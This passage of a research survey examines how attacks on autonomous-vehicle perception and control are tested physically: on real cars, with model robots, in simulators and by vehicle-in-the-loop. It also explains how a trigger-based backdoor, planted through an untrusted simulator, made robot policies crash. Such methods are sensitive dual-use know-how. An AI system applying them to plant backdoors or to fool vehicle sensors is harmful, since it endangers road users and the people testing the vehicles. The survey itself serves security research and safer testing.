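The most recent of these studies concerns stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two pictures taken from slightly different positions. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that a simple repeating pattern can upset the comparison. The software looks for the same detail in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. The distance is then

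$$Z=\frac{f\,B}{\delta}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the gap between the two lenses and $\delta$ the shift in pixels. If every stripe looks alike, the software may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other. Take two lenses 12 centimetres apart with a focal length of 700 pixels. An object 20 metres away shifts by 4.2 pixels, and an error of another 4.2 pixels halves its apparent distance to ten metres. With one commercial camera, Bhupathiraju and colleagues could make an obstacle appear up to 12 metres closer or 20 metres farther away.

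The researchers ran driving tests in a real setting and in a simulator. In the real setting, a half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In the simulator, CARLA, they tested speeds of up to 40 km/h. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) adds that the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and that they had a real vehicle and sensors at the university's controlled testing site.

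The university's account does not specify whether the software braked a moving car or only issued the command. It also gives no reason for the division, but the limits that Sato and colleagues met, a short road and the risk of damage, are a plausible explanation. A higher speed is easy to simulate, whereas a real car at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres during the half-second attack and then needs room to stop.

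Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, pointed out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can have the same effect without an attacker. Testing this weakness on a real vehicle therefore has some value even for people who think roadside attacks are unlikely.

### Why so many tests end in unneeded braking

All three research teams made a real vehicle, or the software connected to it, stop or brake for something that wasn't there or was farther away than it appeared. Only Sato and colleagues let a vehicle hit an obstacle it had failed to detect, and they did so at 5 km/h. Bhupathiraju and colleagues could make an obstacle appear farther away as well as closer, but the real-world driving result they report is emergency braking.

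The preference predates these tests. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) adopts the goal of creating a ghost vehicle five to eight metres ahead, and gives a hard brake in Apollo's simulator as an example of the danger. UC San Diego's *Team develops new attacker device to improve autonomous car safety*, about another attack on radar, also describes the harm as sudden braking.

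Safety is one reason to test attacks that make a car brake for a nonexistent obstacle rather than attacks that make it miss a real one. On an empty road, a car that brakes for nothing just stops, so the team needs neither a soft target nor a safety driver with perfect reactions. The danger in this attack is being hit from behind, and a closed road has no following traffic. A car that misses a real obstacle keeps moving towards it, so the team must choose an obstacle that is safe to hit.

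Causing unneeded braking is also easier than hiding an obstacle. Sato and colleagues note that an injection attack may force a hard brake even if it works for only a few frames. A removal attack has to keep working as the car approaches the obstacle. At 60 km/h, hiding an obstacle from 70 metres to 20 takes three seconds, six times as long as the attack on the stereo camera. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues likewise say that LiDAR removal must work with little interruption close to the target to cause a collision.

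So the bias may partly reflect what attackers could actually achieve. It may also reflect good design, since a car that slows down whenever a sensor seems unreliable turns some missed obstacles into unneeded braking. But the rarer outcome can be much worse. If an attack hides a pedestrian from a car at speed $v$ until the distance is $d$, and the car then brakes at rate $a$, it hits the pedestrian at

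$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{v^2-2ad}$$

At 60 km/h, with the same hard braking as before, a car that detects the pedestrian 15 metres away hits them at 30 km/h. If it detects them at 10 metres, it hits them at 42 km/h, and if it never detects them, it hits them at full speed. In the fast runs, the Livox detector still missed the pedestrian 85% of the time within 20 metres. Whether the few detections it did make would have caused a car to brake, and how soon, depends on the tracker and the planner, and neither was controlling the car.

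Researchers have mostly used simulators and small machines to study the more dangerous outcomes. *AdROD* (2026), a paper about protecting object detectors, reports missed stops in the CARLA simulator at a stop sign with adversarial patches. Without an attack, the simulated car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. Under attack, an undefended car did worse as its speed increased, and at 40 km/h it missed the stop in more than half of the runs under one setting of the attack. Shen and colleagues' simulations showed the reverse, with violations only at 10 mph, their lowest test speed. The attacks and driving software were different, so both results may be right, but neither shows whether a particular real car is safer at 15 km/h or at 40 km/h.

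Attacks on localization could make a vehicle drive off the road. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents a real-world laser attack on localization, but the target was a robot with a LiDAR, not a car.

### Thirty-six cars on a closed highway

Tests of missed obstacles can be run faster than 5 km/h. In July 2025 the Chinese motoring outlet Dongchedi published tests of driver-assistance systems in 36 production cars, run on a real highway it had closed. The cars faced difficult situations rather than attacks, and many drove into the obstacles.

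Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes six highway scenarios. In one, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary car. The others involved roadworks, a truck protruding into the lane at night, an unlit car across two lanes, an aggressive merge and a boar running across the road. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) says the tests used mannequins and mock vehicles, and gives the number of highway tests as 183. Running all 36 cars in all six scenarios would have taken 216 tests, but some cars were too damaged to continue, and Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand in some of the harder scenarios. The stretch of road was 15 kilometres long, according to Supercar Blondie's *Massive safety test of Chinese vehicles examined 36 cars*.

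The closed highway had an advantage over a test track, where some functions might not have worked fully. Electrek notes that some manufacturers allow certain functions only on public roads or only on highways.

Soft targets did not remove all the danger. The Mercedes C-Class's radar sensor broke in the boar test. Most scenarios also included other moving cars, and the systems often swerved before they braked, which forced the drivers alongside to take evasive action. An attack test with the same traffic would put those drivers at similar risk, although they would be members of the test team.

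Dongchedi also tested the cars in nine city scenarios. Across all 15 scenarios, the average pass rate was 35.74%, according to Bridging News, and 58% of the cars stopped safely when a child, presumably a dummy, ran into the road. These failures happened without an attack, so an attack test would also need to run each scenario without the attack for comparison.

Each car attempted each scenario once. A single pass is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%, so the results are a poor basis for ranking cars. The two Teslas each passed five of the six highway scenarios but failed different ones, although Electrek believed they had the same system. Critics said Dongchedi had not controlled the conditions well enough, and some alleged that people had interfered with the cars or blocked their sensors. Dongchedi replied that the results applied only to those specific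 scenarios. KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests* reports that the company also said people had misused its videos to spread false claims.

An attack test would need more repetition. Measuring a success rate of about 20% takes 62 runs, as calculated earlier, so Dongchedi's 183 highway runs would cover roughly three attacks, each on one car at one speed and in one kind of light. The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute ran a larger programme, with thousands of tests on more than 40 popular models, in situations that included disappearing lead cars and animals on the road, according to GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025). At 62 runs per measurement, 3,000 runs would cover about 48 combinations of attack, car, speed and light.

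## Partial substitutes: model cars, robots and real cars in virtual scenes

Many research groups cannot close even a short private road. Five years before the LiDAR tests, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied an attack on automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function that steers a car along the middle of its lane. They had no access to a private test site and concluded that they could not ethically or legally put their altered road surface on a public road, so they split the claim that the attack could cause a crash into parts and tested each in a different setting.

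### One claim divided among three tests

The attack used a patch that looked like a dirty road repair. Its pattern shifted the lane lines that Openpilot's neural network detected in the camera image, so the car steered out of its lane.

The software limits how fast the steering can turn, so at 45 mph a single misread frame moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The attack therefore has to keep working while the car drifts and the camera's view of the patch changes. Sato and colleagues first calculated how the drift and the camera's view would affect each other in 80 scenes from recorded drives, using software to add the patch to the images. The car left its lane in at least 97.5% of cases, after about 0.9 seconds on average.

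The calculation could not show whether a printed patch would have the same effect on a real camera, whether the car would hit anything, or whether its other safety systems would prevent a collision. The team ran three further tests to find out:

| Test | Patch | What was real | What was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature road, 1:12 scale | 4.8 by 12 metres at full scale | Printing, light and camera | Motion, and a car to steer | Openpilot chose to steer 24.5 degrees left, against 0.9 degrees right without the patch |
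| Simulator | 5.4 by 70 metres | Openpilot's software | Camera, road and car | The car crashed in all 360 runs |
| Toyota Camry at 28 mph | None; software supplied its recorded effects | Car, road and built-in safety systems | A patch, and the camera's response to it | The car hit cardboard boxes in ten runs out of ten |

The team made the miniature road by printing a road surface on sheets of paper, then pointed Openpilot's own camera at it from a tripod. The pattern was meant to produce 23.4 degrees of left steering, and the printed version came within 5% of that. It also worked from 45 camera positions and in 12 lighting conditions, though the brightest was only 1,210 lux, about as bright as an overcast midday. Bright sunlight is around 90 times stronger. The camera stood still, so the test left out vibration and motion blur.

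For the final test, the team took the Camry to a little-used dead-end road and placed the boxes just outside its lane. They set the boxes out only when no other vehicle was in sight, and removed them straight after each run. Software replaced the lane detector's output with a recording of the attack's effects in the simulator. The car steered into the boxes in every run with the attack and touched them in none of the ten runs without it.

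The Camry's forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten attack runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, but its automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota had set the system to brake only when a collision was extremely likely. Another possible explanation is that the obstacle was made of cardboard boxes, which reflect radar much more weakly than a metal car does. Driving straight at the boxes without the attack would have shown whether the braking system responded to them.

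The three tests also did not all use the same patch length. The miniature patch represented one 12 metres long, while the patch that caused the simulated crashes was 70 metres long. In the calculations from recorded drives, a 12-metre patch succeeded in only 66% of cases. The miniature test is therefore evidence for a weaker attack than the one that crashed the simulated car.

The recording did not change with the Camry's movement either. If the Camry drifted more slowly than the simulated car, a real patch would have appeared at a different angle in the next frame than it did in the recording, and might have led the system to detect different lane lines.

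Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the whole sequence, from a printed patch to a moving car. For that, they wanted a private site and a way to run Openpilot below 28 mph, the lowest speed at which it would engage on the Camry. Driving more slowly would make a full test safer, but as with the LiDAR test at 5 km/h, a slow collision would show little about a fast one.

### Real cars in virtual scenes

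Feeding recorded effects to the Camry was a simple form of vehicle-in-the-loop testing. In a fuller version, a simulator follows the real car's position during the drive, calculates what the sensors would detect in a virtual scene, and sends the result to the driving software. The car can then brake or swerve for a virtual obstacle on an empty track. If an attack hides the obstacle, the car keeps driving without hitting anything real.

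The simulator has to update the virtual scene with little delay as the real car moves. At 30 mph, a delay of 0.1 seconds puts a virtual obstacle 1.3 metres from where it should be, which could change whether the test records a collision.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetAdv*, describe a platform that links the CARLA simulator to physical vehicles for testing attacks. It has three layers:

- **Attack controls:** Researchers choose an attack and a driving model. The platform includes 23 attacks that alter sensor data and 10 that change the appearance of objects.
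- **Simulation:** CARLA runs the scene and generates the sensor readings. A large language model chooses a vehicle whose behaviour would endanger the test car, and the platform adds other vehicles to make a collision more likely.
- **Physical vehicle:** Hardware carries control commands from the simulation to a real vehicle, which drives in a physical copy of the scene.

The platform supports two small laboratory robots and production cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed. It is unclear from the description how much of each production car's own driving system is used. If a model in the simulator calculates a braking command and a Tesla carries it out, the test covers the Tesla's brakes but not its perception. Testing an attack on the Tesla's perception would require feeding simulated images into its closed software or displaying them to its cameras.

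To measure an attack's effect, Liu and colleagues' platform can also record each time a human driver takes over during vehicle-in-the-loop tests, along with the driver's brain activity and eye movements. More frequent takeovers would suggest a stronger effect, although a nervous driver would also take over more often. The paper gives no speeds, number of runs, takeover rates or collisions from such tests, so it does not yet show how real cars respond to attacks.

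Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that labels such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" do not specify which components of a test are real. Their paper, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests, 28 of which used vehicle-in-the-loop methods with a car on a road or track. They therefore classify the road scene, other road users, perception, localization, vehicle motion and control computer separately. Under this classification, the Camry test had a real road and real vehicle motion but simulated lane perception.

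*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes another platform, in which a real car drives among virtual vehicles that an algorithm controls in response to what the real car does. This would suit a test of the offline-RL backdoor with two overtaking cars. Both attacking cars could be virtual, so nobody would be beside the victim car when it turned left. The simulator could also write the virtual cars' distances directly into the policy's input, as MetaDrive did.

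Such a test would show how a full-size car carries out the sudden turn and whether the turn continues once the car's position has changed. It would not show whether real sensors can recognise the overtaking pattern, but the drive with three human-driven cars suggested earlier could test that. The victim car would still need a wide track.

### Five kinds of attack on a small robot

A small vehicle lets researchers test the whole control loop on real hardware, from the camera to the wheels. Nguyen and colleagues used a JetRacer model car and a Yahboom X3 robot. A neural network used images from a single camera to choose a point on the road to steer towards. Each run began with five seconds of normal driving, followed by an eight-second attack.

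The team ran each version of an attack ten times on the Yahboom, the more powerful platform. The table shows how far the steering departed from normal, on the robot's own scale, and how much the number of processed frames fell:

| Attack | Average steering deviation | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – |
| Image noise, calculated in one step | 0.27 | 21% |
| Image noise, calculated in ten steps | 0.42 | 69% |
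| Replacement of camera images | 0.34 | 1% |
| Tampering with the steering output | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Delayed frames | 0.07 | 75% |
| Dropped frames | 0.08 | 75% |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.27 | None |

Tampering with the steering output had the largest average effect, but its results varied so much that it is the only attack whose steering deviation the paper does not mark as statistically significant. Only the projected lane lines changed the scene in front of the camera. The other attacks all took place in software and assumed that an intruder already had access to the vehicle.

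The ten-step image attack ran on the robot's own computer, and processing a frame took about 35 times as long as usual. The robot therefore steered by images that were old as well as altered. A simulator could easily miss this side effect, because if it pauses the virtual world during each calculation, the delay disappears. An attacker who prepared the images on another computer would not cause this delay, so part of the effect comes from how the team ran the attack.

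Nguyen and colleagues argue that simulations cannot capture such effects, but they did not run the same attacks in a simulator, so their results cannot show how far simulation and hardware disagree. They did find that the two small platforms differed. The JetRacer, for example, was 18% more susceptible than the other to tampering with the steering output.

The figures also don't show how often the robot would crash, because the team did not measure its true path, lane departures or collisions, and a steering error can be harmless if it lasts only a moment. The robot's low speed also makes the delay attacks look mild. If a camera's frame rate falls by 75%, from 30 frames a second to 7.5, a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 27 centimetres before the next frame arrives, while a car at 28 mph travels 1.7 metres.

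### A backdoor that crashed a real robot

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* provides some of the physical evidence missing from Chen and colleagues' work on the overtaking backdoor. It describes an attack in which a developer hides a malicious change in a simulator and releases it, and another team unknowingly uses the simulator to train a robot.

During training, the simulator occasionally shows the policy a trigger. If the policy responds with the target action, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator ignores its commands for a while and carries out random ones. Random actions usually earn less reward than the policy's own choices:

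$$\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim U}\left[Q(s,a')\right]<V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a')$ is the expected future reward after a random action $a'$ in situation $s$, $U$ means that every action is equally likely, and $V(s)$ is the expected reward from following the policy. The training algorithm therefore learns to produce the target action whenever the trigger appears. Unlike the attacker in Chen and colleagues' study, the developer does not have to change or even know the rewards.

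In the main physical test, two small wheeled robots called TurtleBots met at an indoor intersection. The robot with the backdoor used a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in the picture, and was supposed to wait until the other had crossed. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. The robot waited and crossed safely without the foam, but accelerated and hit the other robot when the foam was in view. In one recorded run, it began to stop, then detected the foam and drove on.

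The researchers also trained a larger Fetch robot to carry a ball on a plate to a table. When the foam appeared, the robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

The paper presents these tests as the first in which a reinforcement-learning backdoor made a real robot behave harmfully. This backdoor was in the policy that controlled the robot's movement, whereas the lane-detection backdoor that sent an unmanned vehicle into a bush in 2022 was in a perception network.

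In simulation, the trigger produced the target action 92.3% of the time in the intersection task and 93.2% in the ball-carrying task. The evidence from physical robots consists of videos and speed measurements, with measurements from only two runs per task. This shows that the backdoor can work on hardware, but it is too little to establish how often.

The researchers also made the transfer from simulation easier by building the real test areas to almost the same size as the simulated ones and surrounding them with flat walls to keep other objects out of view. The real depth images were noisier than the simulated ones, but this had little effect on how the robots performed. A street would contain far more things that were not in the policy's training.

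These tests partly answer the objection to backdoor studies done only in simulation. They show that a policy trained in simulation can keep its backdoor when it receives real sensor readings and controls real motors, and that the target action can continue until a collision. They do not test the overtaking trigger, which is much harder to recognise than a piece of foam in front of a camera.

The robots' policies were also trained differently. They learned by driving in a simulator, so the tests provide no evidence about backdoors planted in the recorded drives used for offline RL. They were trained with PPO, which the Nashville team also used for the policy in its production cars. That team built its own simulator, which left an outside developer little opportunity to alter it.

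### What does not scale down

Small vehicles are cheap enough to crash repeatedly. *Teaching Autonomous Systems Hands-On* (2022) gives a hardware cost of about $3,500 for an F1TENTH, a one-tenth-scale research car, which is a small fraction of the cost of a self-driving test vehicle. Small cars also need very little room. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) describes tests with F1TENTH cars in a 7-by-3-metre laboratory space, where a projector displays the virtual road on the floor.

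But a model car does not behave like a full-size car with every measurement divided by ten. Its stopping distance and kinetic energy follow from

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a},\qquad E=\frac{mv^2}{2}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before braking, $a$ the braking rate and $m$ the mass. Take a 3-kilogram model, 49 centimetres long, at the 2 metres a second that Nguyen and colleagues' robots reached. Compare it with a 1,500-kilogram car, 4.9 metres long, at the 28 mph of the Camry test. Suppose that both begin to brake after a computing delay of 0.1 seconds, and then slow at 7 metres per second squared. The middle column shows the same model at a speed chosen to give the correct braking distance for its size:

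| | Model at 2 m/s | Model at 4 m/s | Full-size car at 12.5 m/s (28 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 6 joules | About 23 joules | About 117,000 joules |
| Distance during the delay | 0.20 m | 0.40 m | 1.25 m |
| Braking distance | 0.29 m | 1.12 m | 11.2 m |
| Total stopping distance | 0.49 m | 1.5 m | 12.4 m |
| Total in vehicle lengths | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The model car stops sooner because it is slower. Its lower mass does not affect the stopping distance in this calculation, because a heavier car also presses its tyres harder against the road.

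That difference could reverse the result of an attack test. Suppose an attack hides an obstacle until a full-size car is eight metres away. The car needs 12.4 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle. In the one-tenth-scale version, the obstacle appears when the model is 80 centimetres away, and the model stops with about 30 centimetres to spare. A researcher who tested only the model would conclude that the attack was harmless.

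Driving the model faster solves only part of the problem. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so to make it ten times shorter, the speed has to be divided by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, which gives the 4 metres a second in the middle column. But at that speed the model travels 3.2 times too far for its size during the computing delay, unless its computer responds in about 32 milliseconds instead of 100. Nguyen and colleagues also found that above 3 metres a second, steering became less stable even without an attack, which made the effect of an attack harder to identify.

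Tyre grip can cause another error. According to *Teaching Autonomous Systems Hands-On*, F1TENTH cars can accelerate at about 15 metres per second squared. A model braking that hard from 4 metres per second would stop in about half the distance it should for its scale. *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022), a survey of autonomous racing, adds that small cars have different sensors and computers from real racing cars, and that a real car handles differently because of its chassis stiffness.

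Camera tests scale down better than LiDAR tests. A sign one-tenth the normal size fills the same part of a camera image at one-tenth the distance, so the miniature road was a reasonable test of printing and light. LiDAR is harder to scale because it measures actual distance. A 3-centimetre error matters little when a pedestrian is 20 metres away, but in a one-tenth-scale scene it represents 30 centimetres. A LiDAR with a range of 100 metres would also cover the equivalent of a kilometre, so the test would show little about objects that a real car detects late.

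A small robot also usually lacks much of a car's driving software, which can make an attack look stronger than it is. Nguyen and colleagues' robots steered with one camera and had no second type of sensor to check the camera's readings against. In Shen and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the tracker often kept a car braking for a stop sign after the detector had lost the sign. An attack could therefore succeed on a robot because its software is simple, or fail because the robot is slow, and these two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

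Researchers have done little to measure these differences. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, nine used small vehicles or robots, and only one examined whether such a vehicle was a valid substitute for a full-size car. A team could run the same policy and trigger on a robot and on a full-size car, then compare how much the response changes. The target action could be the harmless slowdown suggested earlier.
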